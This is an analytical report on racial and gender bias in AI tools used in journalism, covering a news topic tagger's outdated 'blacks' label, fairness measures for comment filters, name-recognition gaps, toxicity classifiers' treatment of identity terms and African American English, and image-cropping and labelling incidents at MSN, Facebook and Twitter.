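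They did this for twenty randomly chosen articles from each set, all with scores above 0.2, and averaged the weights of the ten most influential words. "Racial" and "racism" pushed the score up. So did "Hispanic", "minorities" and "women", which suggests that the Times and the Google News sources wrote about these groups in similar ways or in the same stories. Words for Asian Americans, Jewish people and gay or transgender people did not appear. The researchers suggest that the sample may have missed them, that the press may have written about them differently, or that their rights may have received less coverage between 1987 and 2007.

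Eighty articles are too few to settle which explanation is right. All of them had passed the threshold, so they also provide more evidence about why the tagger applied the label than about why it failed to apply it.

LIME's formula can also mislead, because it assumes that each word adds a fixed amount to a story's score regardless of the other words. Suppose either "racial" or "racism" raises the score from 0.04 to 0.36, but having both raises it no further. If the four versions of the story (with both words, only "racial", only "racism", or neither) count equally, the best-fitting formula adds 0.16 for each word. It then predicts 0.44 instead of 0.36 for the story with both words, and 0.12 instead of 0.04 for the story with neither. The researchers acknowledge this criticism but still found LIME useful as one of several methods.

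### Reading the highest-scoring stories

A list of influential words shows little about their context, so the researchers also examined the 25 articles with the highest "blacks" scores in each set. One person read each article, summarised it, noted whether it presented a Black person or community and whether it used the word "black" or "blacks", and copied key quotations.

The top stories in both the labelled Times articles and the national news of 2023 were mainly about police, juries and lawsuits. Some covered diversity in police forces or violence against Black people, and racism was a constant theme. The Times articles without the label covered a wider range of subjects, most often history and educational institutions. The top stories from Black outlets were also more varied, with less about policing, more about individuals, and accounts of harm done by institutions.

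Bhargava and colleagues take this as support for earlier findings that coverage of Black Americans concentrates on crime, victimhood and poverty, but it is weak evidence for that because the tagger selected the stories. A story about a Black architect winning a prize may have appeared in the same papers and scored 0.1. The result is much better evidence about the tagger, which gave its highest scores for a label covering a whole group of people to stories about courts and police. A tool that used the label to find stories of interest to Black readers would list those stories first.

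The researchers also had the impression that high-scoring articles leaned left politically, though they didn't measure this. It would be worth checking, because if left-leaning outlets use the word "racism" more often, any ranking that uses the racial tag could favour them without anyone noticing.

None of the researchers identifies as Black American, which they list as a limitation. They asked Black researchers and newspaper editors for comments during the study.

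### "Racism" and "BLM"

The researchers used the earlier results to guess where the tagger might go wrong on current news, then picked eight recent articles to test those guesses. They report results for six, all from CNN or Fox News.

| Story | Score for "blacks" | Label applied at 0.2? |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Asian discrimination during Covid-19 (Fox News) | 0.35 | Yes |
| Anti-Asian discrimination during Covid-19 (CNN) | 0.04 | No |
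| Three stories on Black Lives Matter | 0.65 to 0.77 | Yes |
| Black Lives Matter fundraising (Fox News) | 0.02 | No |

The Fox News story on anti-Asian hate got the "blacks" label mainly because it contained the word "racism". The tagger treated the similar CNN story as health news. Bhargava and colleagues had suspected that "blacks" might be a general label for stories about racism, and they describe it as partly a "racism detector". But these two stories suggest that the tagger responded to the word "racism" itself, so a story on the same subject could go unlabelled.

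In the three Black Lives Matter stories with high scores, the strongest predictor was the word "Black". The fundraising story mostly used the acronym "BLM" and scored close to zero. In older American news, "BLM" usually meant the Bureau of Land Management, the federal agency that manages public land. A word embedding trained on such news will probably place the acronym closer to words about cattle grazing than to words about civil rights.

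The researchers chose these examples because they expected problems, so the examples show that both kinds of mistake happen but not how often. *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools* (Savage, 2025), a summary on Media Cloud's website, generalizes from a single tested story when it reports that the tagger entirely missed stories using only "BLM".

*MIT News Classify*, a 2020 package from the Tegmark Group at MIT, is a second tagger trained on the same corpus. Its documentation includes a sentence about basketball players boycotting a game after police shot Jacob Blake, a Black man in Wisconsin. One of the package's models tags the sentence "blacks" and "boycotts". Two others appear to label a story about a Covid-19 outbreak "acquired immune deficiency syndrome", a plausible mistake because the training data ended in 2007, before Covid-19 appeared.

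A strange label can also come from a model that is simply inaccurate. Another model in the package tags the basketball sentence "hurricanes and tropical storms", probably for that reason, since the Times's history of covering race doesn't explain it. A single odd result from any tagger could be the same kind of error. The evidence against the Media Cloud tagger is stronger because the LIME results had already pointed to "racism" before the researchers tried the Asian-American stories.

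### Which repair fixes which fault

The tagger has three faults. Its category is outdated, it treats the word "racism" as a sign that a story is about Black people, and it doesn't recognise newer vocabulary. The usual repairs are changing the threshold, relabelling the training articles or retraining the classifier, but none of them fixes all three faults.

Changing the threshold is the easiest fix. At 0.2, the tagger gets two of the six test stories wrong. At 0.5, it gets only one wrong, because the Fox News story on anti-Asian hate loses the label and the three high-scoring Black Lives Matter stories keep it. But no threshold gets all six right, because changing it doesn't change how the tagger scores stories. The fundraising story scores only 0.02, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also give the label to both stories about anti-Asian discrimination. Raising the threshold would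 also likely harm Black newspapers, as described above.

Fixing the outdated category starts with deciding what the tag is for, since the old label combined "stories about Black people", "stories about racism" and "stories of interest to Black readers", which are different categories. Someone would then have to reread and relabel at least the 22,332 articles that carry the tag, and a good sample of those that don't. Media Cloud could have just displayed "Black Americans" wherever the tagger returned "blacks". That would have spared users the old term, but the same stories about courts and police would have appeared under the new name.

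Relabelling would also have to address missing categories. The Times indexers had labels for Asian subjects, but the tagger learned only the 600 most common labels, and these were too rare to be included. It therefore had no label for Asian Americans to apply to the two Covid-19 stories. Adding one would help readers find such stories, but the tagger might still apply "blacks" as well, because this kind of classifier can give one story several labels.

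The weight on "racism" comes from the mix of articles, so renaming the label and retraining on the same archive would reproduce it. The classifier needs examples in which "racism" appears in stories about other groups and the label for Black people is absent, which are plentiful in recent news. A paired-input test could then check the repair by replacing "Asian" with "Black" throughout a story about racism. The score for the label for Black people should rise sharply. If it hardly changes, the tagger is still responding mostly to "racism".

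Cleaning the labels automatically could make this fault worse. Mozzherina's method finds the word stems most closely associated with each tag, then reassigns tags on articles that lack the expected stems. The method, tested on about 90,000 Times articles from 2005, is meant to make tags more consistent, which helps for most topics. But if "racism" is one of the typical stems for "blacks", an article about a Black architect that never mentions racism is among those most at risk of losing the tag, and removing it would strengthen the stereotype.

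Vocabulary drift, the change in the words people use for the same subject, requires retraining on articles newer than the Times corpus, which stopped in 2007. This tagger's word embedding would need updating too, since it places "BLM" according to older usage. Bhargava and colleagues also expect the tagger to have trouble with the #SayHerName movement and the American government's campaigns against diversity programmes. Retraining once won't solve the problem for long, because the next movement will have a name that no current archive contains. The BBC avoided much of this problem with its tagger, Starfruit, by retraining it often on newly tagged stories.

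Nobody has shown that the Media Cloud label changed what a newspaper published or what its readers saw. The label was part of a research tool, so the likely harm was to studies that used the tool's labels to count coverage. The Times's research lab trained a tagger called Editor, but Nieman Lab reported that it might never be used outside the lab. The MIT package came closer to public use because the group used some of its models in Improve the News, a news aggregator. The package's documentation does not say whether the aggregator used the "blacks" tag.

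Media Cloud no longer has this problem in its old form. *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) lists what the rebuilt archive stores about each story, and theme labels are not included. The paper attributes the general cut in such data to the difficulty of maintaining it at that scale, not to concerns about bias.

Newer projects can avoid archive labels. *The Media Bias Detector* (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to label news almost as soon as it appears. An editor can replace an outdated category in such a system by rewriting an instruction, and a recent model will have been trained on many uses of "BLM". The model could still link the word "racism" too closely with Black people, because the two often appear together in its training text also. Running the two Covid-19 stories through it would be a quick first check for this.

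## Unequal error rates in name tagging and comment moderation

Measuring how often a system like the Media Cloud tagger makes each kind of mistake requires comparing its output with correct answers and counting the mistakes separately for each group.

The false positive rate is the share of items that get a label, out of all those that shouldn't. The false negative rate is the share that don't get the label, out of all those that should. Suppose a town has two groups, the Ardens and the Brells, and its local paper installs a filter that holds abusive comments for a moderator. An editor checks the filter's decisions on 1,000 comments about each group.

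| | Comments about Ardens | Comments about Brells |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive, held | 285 | 60 |
| Abusive, published | 15 | 40 |
| Harmless, held | 70 | 45 |
| Harmless, published | 630 | 855 |
| False positive rate | 70/700 = 10% | 45/900 = 5% |
| False negative rate | 15/300 = 5% | 40/100 = 40% |
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 91.5% |

The filter is equally accurate for both groups, but it is twice as likely to hold a harmless comment about Ardens as one about Brells, and eight times as likely to let through an abusive comment about Brells as one about Ardens. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it counts both kinds of mistake together, and the 25 extra false alarms for Ardens equal the 25 extra misses for Brells.

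### Equal error rates and equal flagging

If engineers retrain the filter until it holds 5% of harmless comments and misses 10% of abusive ones about each group, it meets a standard researchers call equalised odds. It would then hold 305 comments about Ardens (270 abusive and 35 harmless) and 135 about Brells (90 abusive and 45 harmless). An editor who wanted the filter to hold the same share of comments about each group, a standard known as demographic parity, would still call it biased.

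More retraining won't settle the disagreement. If p is the base rate, meaning the share of comments that really are abusive, then

share held = p × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − p) × false positive rate

When both groups have the same error rates, the gap in the share of comments held equals the gap in base rates multiplied by (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate). Here that is 0.20 × 0.85, or 17 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the two error rates add up to 1, and a filter whose error rates add up to 1 holds harmless comments as often as abusive ones. The paper could make the shares match by holding only 135 comments about Ardens, but at least 165 of the 300 abusive ones would then appear on the site.

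Moderators would also notice that one in three held comments about Brells is harmless, compared with about one in nine about Ardens.

In practice, the share of comments that are toxic can differ widely depending on which group they mention. For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), raters labeled 1.8 million comments from online forums. They judged 8% of all the comments toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people.

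Equal error rates seem a better aim for a comment filter than equal flagging rates, because flagging the same share of comments about every group would leave the most abuse online for the groups that attract the most. But error rates are measured against human raters' labels, so they won't reveal a bias that the filter shares with the raters.

### Names that taggers miss

Before a newsroom can automatically link a story to pages about the people in it, software has to find their names. In this task, called named entity recognition, the software labels each name in a text as a person, place, organisation or something else. For years the standard data for training and testing such software was CoNLL-2003, a set of Reuters newswire articles from 1996.

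*Man is to Person as Woman is to Location* (Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues, 2019) tested five taggers on American baby names from 139 years of records, placing each name in nine short templates such as "Charlotte is a person". With names weighted by the number of babies who received them, every tagger missed a larger share of girls than boys. The Flair tagger marked Charlotte, the name of 12,940 girls born in 2018, as a place, and did the same with Sofia, Victoria and Madison. Some boys' names, such as Jordan, were also marked as places.

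Software updates didn't reliably fix these errors. One version of Stanford's CoreNLP tagged the name Charlotte as a location and didn't tag June at all. The next version tagged Charlotte as a city and June as a date. An update to one model from spaCy, a popular open-source toolkit, raised the error rate about twice as much for girls' names as for boys'.

Mehrabi and colleagues point to the training data as a likely cause. Female names made up 42% of the names they matched in CoNLL-2003, compared with 62% of the distinct names in the birth records. That baseline is questionable because it counts distinct names rather than people. Parents choose from a wider variety of names for girls, so a newspaper could write about equal numbers of women and men and still fall short of 62%. Many of the missed names are also the names of cities or months, which would confuse a tagger that makes little use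 of the surrounding sentence, regardless of how many women were in its training data.

Mishra, He and Belli, researchers at Twitter, tested race and gender together in *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2020). They put 123 first names associated with eight groups into sentences such as "Alya told Jasmine that Andrew could pay with cash." They also included an invented name, "Syedtiastephen", to see how well each tagger did from context and spelling alone. The table shows how often four of the six taggers recognised a name as a person.

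| Names associated with | CoreNLP | spaCy (large) | Debiased embedding | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 79% | 89% | 70% | 89% |
| Black men | 89% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| Hispanic women | 86% | 84% | 85% | 83% |
| Hispanic men | 86% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Muslim women | 87% | 83% | 85% | 81% |
| Muslim men | 95% | 83% | 78% | 93% |
| White women | 97% | 96% | 96% | 91% |
| White men | 97% | 93% | 96% | 91% |
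| Invented name | 77% | 30% | 47% | 93% |

CoreNLP recognised Black women's names barely more often than a made-up name. The tagger in the third column had the widest gap of the four taggers, even though it used a word embedding that its makers had adjusted to remove gender and ethnic bias. ELMo, which represents each word using its letters and context, had the narrowest gap. It gave White names no special advantage, but it missed nearly one in five Muslim women's names.

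In the CoNLL-2003 training articles, the White men's names on the list appeared 148 times and the Black women's names never appeared. These counts explain only part of the gap in error rates. The White women's names appeared 17 times and the Hispanic men's names 89 times, yet a tagger trained on these articles with a standard word embedding found 97% of the White women's names and 79% of the Hispanic men's. The embedding came from a much larger body of web text and probably placed "Heather" near other names that the tagger knew. "Santiago" is also a city, which may have made it harder to recognize as a person's name.

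The two studies disagree about gender. Mishra and colleagues found that gender mattered less than race and that CoreNLP did equally well on the names of White women and White men. However, Mishra and colleagues used only 15 or 16 names per group, so a few unusual names could move a group's average even across millions of sentences. Mehrabi and colleagues used tens of thousands of names but did not look at race.

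Mishra and colleagues also ran the sentences in lower case, as people often type online. The racial gap almost disappeared, but only because CoreNLP then missed more than 94% of the names in every group.

If a newsroom's tagger misses a name, the story could fail to appear on the page about that person. Missed names could also distort an audit of how often women are named. If women are 30% of the people named in an archive, and the tagger misses 10% of the women and 3% of the men, a count based on its output will put women at about 28%, which slightly exaggerates their underrepresentation.

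These results are for software from 2018 and 2019, and comparable tests of the taggers and language models in use in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Newer models use context much better and would probably recognise Charlotte as a person, but this is a guess until someone repeats the tests. That would be easy, since the tests need only a list of names and access to the tagger.

### How "gay" came to predict toxicity

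In 2017, the New York Times had 14 moderators reviewing about 12,000 comments a day, and it opened only a tenth of its articles to comments. The Times worked with Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective, to build Moderator, a tool that would choose which comments staff should review first. According to Digiday's *How The New York Times moderates 12,000 comments a day*, the tool learned from 16 million comments that Times staff had moderated by hand, and the Times hoped to open 80% of its articles to comments by the end of the year. Rajadesingan found in *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* that the number of articles open to comments rose when the Times adopted AI-assisted moderation, but rose less for contentious social issues.

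By then Jigsaw knew that its toxicity models had a problem with such issues. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, describe early Jigsaw classifiers that gave high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The training data were 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set, then the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was roughly

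0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A classifier that used only that word would therefore usually be right to predict "toxic". "Black" was much less skewed. It appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, so about 11% of the comments containing it were toxic.

This can happen even if every comment is labelled correctly. People who attack gay people use the word "gay", and the training data contained too few ordinary conversations that used it. To correct this, Dixon and colleagues added harmless examples until comments containing each affected word were toxic about as often as comments in general. They balanced short and long comments separately because short ones were more often toxic.

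The researchers took the 4,620 harmless examples they added from Wikipedia articles, so they didn't need people to label new comments. They checked 1,000 of the examples and found that 99.5% were harmless. By the same rough arithmetic as before, about 640 training comments contained "gay" and about 370 of those were toxic, so that word alone would have needed around 3,200 additions.

To test the result, the researchers inserted about 50 identity words into simple toxic and harmless sentences. They calculated how far each word's false positive rate was from the overall rate, then added up the differences. The total fell by 29%, so most of the unevenness remained, even on simple sentences built around the words the researchers had set out to fix. Adding 4,620 random Wikipedia passages instead raised the total slightly, so the improvement came from the choice of examples and not from having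 more text. The classifier still judged ordinary comments about as well as before.

### Measuring bias without choosing a threshold

False positive rates depend on the threshold, and each publisher that used Perspective chose its own. Borkan and colleagues, also at Jigsaw, therefore proposed measures calculated from the scores themselves. The measures are based on a standard statistic called AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmless comment scores lower than a randomly chosen toxic one. AUC is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing. The researchers calculate it three times, using different sets of comments each time.

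| Measure | Harmless comments | Toxic comments | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | The classifier confuses harmless and toxic comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC | Mention the group | All others | Harmless comments about the group score too high |
| BNSP AUC | All others | Mention the group | Toxic comments about the group score too low |

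Suppose two harmless comments about Ardens score 0.3 and 0.6, and two abusive ones about Ardens score 0.8 and 0.9. The subgroup AUC is a perfect 1. The BPSN AUC compares the harmless comments about Ardens with abusive comments on other subjects. If two such abusive comments score 0.5 and 0.7, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the BPSN AUC is 0.75. In the fourth pair, the harmless comment scores 0.6 and the abusive one 0.5. No single threshold can catch every abusive comment without also holding that harmless one.

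Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth version, which Jigsaw had trained with extra harmless examples. On the simple test sentences, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual", from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay" and from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian". The first model therefore gave a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without the word more than half the time.

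Results were weaker on real comments, improving for most groups in comments shorter than 100 characters but changing much less across comments of all lengths. Jigsaw had added most of the new examples to short comments, where the bias had been worst. It had added none for "black" or "Asian", and results for short comments mentioning those groups didn't improve. This suggests that the new examples caused the improvement for other groups. It also shows the remedy's main weakness, which is that someone has to think of each word in advance.

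A bias could remain even where the ordering improved. When Borkan and colleagues compared harmless sentences with each other, the newer model still gave the one containing "gay" the higher score about 97% of the time. This may not matter at a high threshold, because all of these sentences pass. But a publisher that lowered its threshold to catch more abuse would hold the sentences about gay people first.

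### African American English

A filter can also make more mistakes with comments written by members of a group, even if the comments never mention the group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, though many don't use it and some other people do. At the time, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but it gave a score of 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the dialect understand as harmless.

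Researchers trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. It was 94.3% accurate on tweets in African American English and 87.5% accurate on tweets in the English typical of White users. Yet it wrongly labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive White-aligned tweets.

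Those figures are compatible only if the test set contained very few inoffensive tweets in African American English. The classifier got 46.3% of these wrong, but its total error on the dialect was 5.7%, so they made up at most about 12% of the dialect's tweets. Crowd workers had labelled the rest, at least about 88%, offensive. The classifier could therefore achieve high accuracy by calling nearly all the dialect's tweets offensive.

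A classifier trained on a second dataset, of 100,000 tweets, wrongly labelled 26.0% of tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of White-aligned tweets. It also wrongly labelled as normal 30.5% of the White-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, compared with 4.2% of such tweets in African American English.

Because Twitter doesn't record race, Sap and colleagues used software that estimates dialect from a tweet's words. This is a weak point, since some of the words that signal the dialect also strike raters as offensive. But they also tested the first classifier on tweets from people who had stated their race in a survey, and it was still 1.5 times as likely to label a Black author's tweet offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found racial bias in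 classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

The bias persists in software that might now replace Perspective. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a popular open model trained on data that Jigsaw released. On average, the model scored African American English 1.8 times as high as standard American English for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". The larger ratio may be less alarming than it sounds, because a score could rise from 0.001 to 0.0088, for example, and still be far below any threshold a publisher would use.

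### Are the raters to blame?

Dixon and colleagues' remedy corrects the mix of examples but relies on the labels being right. One objection is that the labels are wrong for dialect, because raters who don't speak African American English mistake friendly remarks for insults. If so, more examples labeled by the same raters would only teach the classifier the same mistake.

Sap and colleagues asked three groups of crowd workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. One group got no extra information, another was told the tweet's likely dialect, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of answers were "yes" in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third. All three groups saw the same tweets, so the way researchers had collected them can't explain the difference.

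The experiment doesn't prove that the lower figures are correct. About three-quarters of the workers were White, and some may have answered more leniently once race was mentioned to avoid seeming prejudiced. But other evidence also suggests that raters contribute to the bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on moderation, describes a 2022 experiment in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic. They were also less likely to see anti-Black language as toxic, so general strictness can't explain their answers.

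Sampling still matters, because the 25,000-tweet dataset came from a Twitter search for terms in an online database of hate speech. Black speakers use some of those terms among themselves without hostility, so the search would find many such tweets and miss the dialect's everyday conversation. The drop from 42.5% to about 30% suggests that raters' unfamiliarity with the dialect is an important cause, but the drop is far too small for this alone to explain why almost nine in ten of the dialect's tweets in that test set were labeled "offensive".

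Outsiders can't separate the two causes in Perspective's case, because Jigsaw never documented its rating process. Either way, the remedy that helped with "gay" would be harder to apply to African American English, because Wikipedia articles contain plenty of harmless sentences about gay people but hardly any in the dialect. A publisher would have to collect harmless comments in the dialect and find raters who could recognise them as harmless.

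A text-only score leaves out other context besides dialect. The same review describes a test by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) in which a toxicity service rated many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often use mock insults and reclaimed slurs with friends, and white nationalists can express hatred in polite language.

### What publishers use now

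December 2026 is Perspective's last month. Jigsaw told publishers in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it would take no new requests after February 2026 and would not help them move to another service. Little public information exists on how many news sites still rely on Perspective, or on what the Times and others that once used it will use next year.

Moderators at the Financial Times couldn't keep up with hundreds of stories a week and had to close some comment threads, according to *Keeping the conversation clean*, so the newspaper brought in an AI tool. Staff checked its every decision for the first couple of months. Talking Biz News' *How the FT is using AI for its comments section* reports that the tool now catches most sexist and racist comments, although the newspaper's community editor said after six months that it was "not perfect" and "still learning". Catching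 most abuse means a low false negative rate, but it doesn't show how often the tool holds harmless comments, or whether it does so more often for some groups of readers than for others.

Publishers looking for a replacement have several options, but each has some of the old problems. Hartmann and colleagues note that Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and therefore reflects their definition of toxicity. According to its documentation, Detoxify treats swearing as toxic whatever the writer's intent. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with 13 fixed categories, but the company can change the underlying model without changing its name.

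When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version of Perspective, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 moved the other way. A newspaper that kept the same threshold throughout could have begun publishing many more borderline comments without anyone there deciding to.

Newer models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let the publisher write its moderation policy in ordinary language. An editor could state that describing oneself as gay is not abuse, or that swearing between friends is acceptable, without collecting thousands of new examples. The publisher would have to test whether the model follows such a rule equally well for every group, using its own readers' comments and raters who understand how those readers write. Until December 31, it can run the same comments through Perspective for comparison. After that, it will have to rely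 on saved scores, such as those Hartmann and colleagues released for 5.9 million pieces of text.

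## Racial errors in choosing, cropping and labelling news images

DW Innovation's *The Visual AI Revolution That Isn't Yet* reports that newsrooms have automated much of their image cropping and increasingly rely on AI to tag and search their archives. When such software makes a mistake that looks racist, the public usually sees a screenshot, without the kind of counts used to calculate error rates for comment filters. A screenshot proves that the mistake happened, but not that the software makes it more often with one racial group than with another.

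### The wrong singer on MSN

MSN, Microsoft's news site, republishes articles from other outlets. In late May 2020, Microsoft decided to replace the people who chose and edited those articles with software, laying off around 50 in the United States and 27 in Britain. In early June, the site ran an article about the racism that Jade Thirlwall, a singer in the British pop group Little Mix, had faced at school. The photograph instead showed Leigh-Anne Pinnock, the other mixed-race member of the four-woman band. Thirlwall complained on Instagram that such mix-ups happened to the two of them all the time.

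The Irish Times' *Microsoft's robot editor confuses mixed-race Little Mix singers*, a reprint of the Guardian's original report, cites company sources who said the software had picked the image. Microsoft first said only that it had replaced the picture. In an update to The Verge's *Microsoft's AI journalists confuse mixed-race Little Mix singers* (2020), it said that it had been testing a feature that took an alternative image from the original article's page instead of the first one, and that the mistake had nothing to do with bias.

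If Microsoft's explanation is right, the software may not have tried to recognise anyone. A feature that picked one of Thirlwall's three bandmates at random would have shown Pinnock one time in three, so the choice of Pinnock is weak evidence that the software confused two mixed-race faces. But Microsoft had an obvious interest in giving this explanation, and outsiders couldn't check it because neither statement described the model or its training data.

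Some later accounts leave out the explanation. The Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Understand algorithmic bias in journalism* presents the case as an example of algorithms failing to tell people of colour apart. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft's AI Editor Causes Job Losses and Misidentification Incident at MSN News* also treats it as misidentification. That may be what happened, but neither account gives evidence for it.

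The incident is better evidence about MSN's editing, since nobody noticed before publication that a story about racism had a photograph of the wrong woman. Human editors make such mistakes too. Earlier that year, the BBC had apologised for using footage of LeBron James in a report on the death of Kobe Bryant. But MSN's remaining staff had limited control over the software. Their managers told them to delete the Guardian's report if the software republished it, and warned that the software might publish it again.

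### Facebook's "primates" prompt

In September 2021, Facebook asked people who had watched a Daily Mail video whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". The video, then more than a year old, showed a white man apparently calling the police on a group of Black men, and then officers arresting a Black tenant at his own home. Michigan Public's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* reports that Darci Groves, a former Facebook employee, posted a screenshot of the prompt after a friend saw it.

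Facebook apologised the next day. In a statement quoted in TheWrap's *Facebook Apologizes for Automated 'Primates' Label on Video of Black Men*, the company said it had switched off the entire topic recommendation feature while it looked for the cause. It acknowledged that its AI was "not perfect" but did not describe the model or the training data.

Racial bias was a reasonable suspicion, because Google's photo software had labelled pictures of Black people "gorillas" in 2015. But the prompt alone isn't enough to identify the cause. The video also showed white people, and a topic label for a whole video might come from its images, its text or the other videos its viewers watched. The repair would depend on the cause. If the image classifier was at fault, it needed different training examples, but those wouldn't fix a fault in how Facebook used viewing records.

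Google had responded to its own error by removing the labels "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". Reporters for The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) searched a collection of 44 images that included several kinds of primate. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Removing a label prevents the insult, but it also stops the software from finding real gorillas and doesn't show whether the software still confuses them with people.

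### What a screenshot leaves out

A screenshot of one mislabelled video can't show whether software makes that error more often for one group than for another. Suppose a video site has 10 million videos of Ardens and 50 million of Brells, and its software has wrongly given ten of the Arden videos an animal label. If it has also mislabelled 50 Brell videos this way, the error rate is one in a million for both groups. If it has mislabelled only five, the error is ten times as common for Ardens.

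Collecting more screenshots may not help, because people are more likely to share a mistake that repeats an old racist insult. If Facebook's software had labelled a video of a white family's picnic with an absurd topic, few people would have sent it to a newspaper.

Showing a racial disparity therefore requires the number of images or videos the software handled, a comparison group, and enough trials to rule out chance. But one case is enough to show that the prompt was offensive and that Facebook should have prevented it, especially six years after Google's case.

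### From complaints to a test at Twitter

Twitter's cropping software drew similar complaints, but Twitter published measurements. From 2018, the company used a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first, to choose the visible part of a photo in the timeline. It trained the model on eye-tracking data showing where people's eyes settled when they looked at pictures. The model scored each point on a grid over the photo, and the software cropped around the highest-scoring point. Faces, text and strong contrast tended to score highly. If the left and right halves of the grid had almost the same scores, the software cropped to the centre instead.

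In September 2020, users noticed that the preview of a picture from a Zoom call showed a white man and cut out his Black colleague. Others then made tall images with Barack Obama at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell at the other. According to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), they also swapped the two men's positions, and the crop still appeared to favour McConnell. The swap ruled out position as the cause, but other differences between the two photographs could still have explained the result.

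Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that it had tested its cropping software before launch and found no racial or gender bias, though it regretted not publishing the test. Twitter had run 200 trials for each pair of groups. With so few, chance alone can move a result about seven percentage points either way from an even split, so the test could easily have missed a modest disparity.

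Three Twitter researchers, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, then ran a much larger test in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They used photographs of celebrities whose gender and ethnicity were listed in Wikidata, a public database. For each comparison, they drew one photo at random from each of two groups, joined the photos side by side and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pair of groups. A choice between two people has no correct answer, so the researchers used demographic parity as their standard, meaning that each group should be chosen half the time.

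| Comparison | Group chosen more often | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

These differences are much smaller than the viral examples might suggest. The software chose the Black person in 46% of the racial comparisons, so anyone could quickly have found a picture that seemed to disprove the bias.

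The researchers give a margin of error of one percentage point for each pair of groups, which accounts for the random drawing of pairs. But the pairs reuse the same photos, and only 213 of those show White women. A rough calculation based on the number of photos gives a margin of about three points for the comparison of White and Black men, and four or five for the women. Chance still would not easily explain the racial gap among women, but it may explain the one among men.

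The cropping rule also amplified small differences in score. If one face scores 0.81 and another 0.80, the preview shows the first every time. Yee and colleagues call this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for choosing the option with the highest score. Choosing a point at random, weighted by score, would give both people a chance of appearing, but the same photo could then have a different preview each time someone posted it.

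### Why the size of the gap kept changing

Yee and colleagues suspected that contrast explained part of the result, because most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. When they scored each photo separately before comparing it with another, the gap between White and Black women shrank and the gap between White and Black men reversed, but the preference for women remained. They stressed that contrast would not excuse the disparity. They did not test whether the eye-tracking data had contributed to it.

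*Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, an outside audit by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, used more uniform photographs. The faces had neutral expressions and came from the Chicago Faces Dataset, a collection of portraits taken under controlled conditions. The researchers put two faces of equal size at opposite ends of a tall image, like the one of Obama and McConnell, with a white strip between them. They tested 500 images for each pair of groups on Twitter's software, Google's software, and Apple's saliency model combined with Twitter's cropping rule.

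| Software | White woman kept | Black woman kept | White man kept | Black man kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 409 | 91 | 294 | 206 |
| Google | 180 | 209 | 128 | 265 |
| Apple | 104 | 396 | 137 | 363 |

Google's totals are lower because it sometimes cropped to the white strip and cut out both people. Google's small gap between women could be chance, but the other gaps are too large to be. On the original picture of Obama and McConnell, Google's software chose Obama, while Apple's highest-scoring point was on McConnell's red tie.

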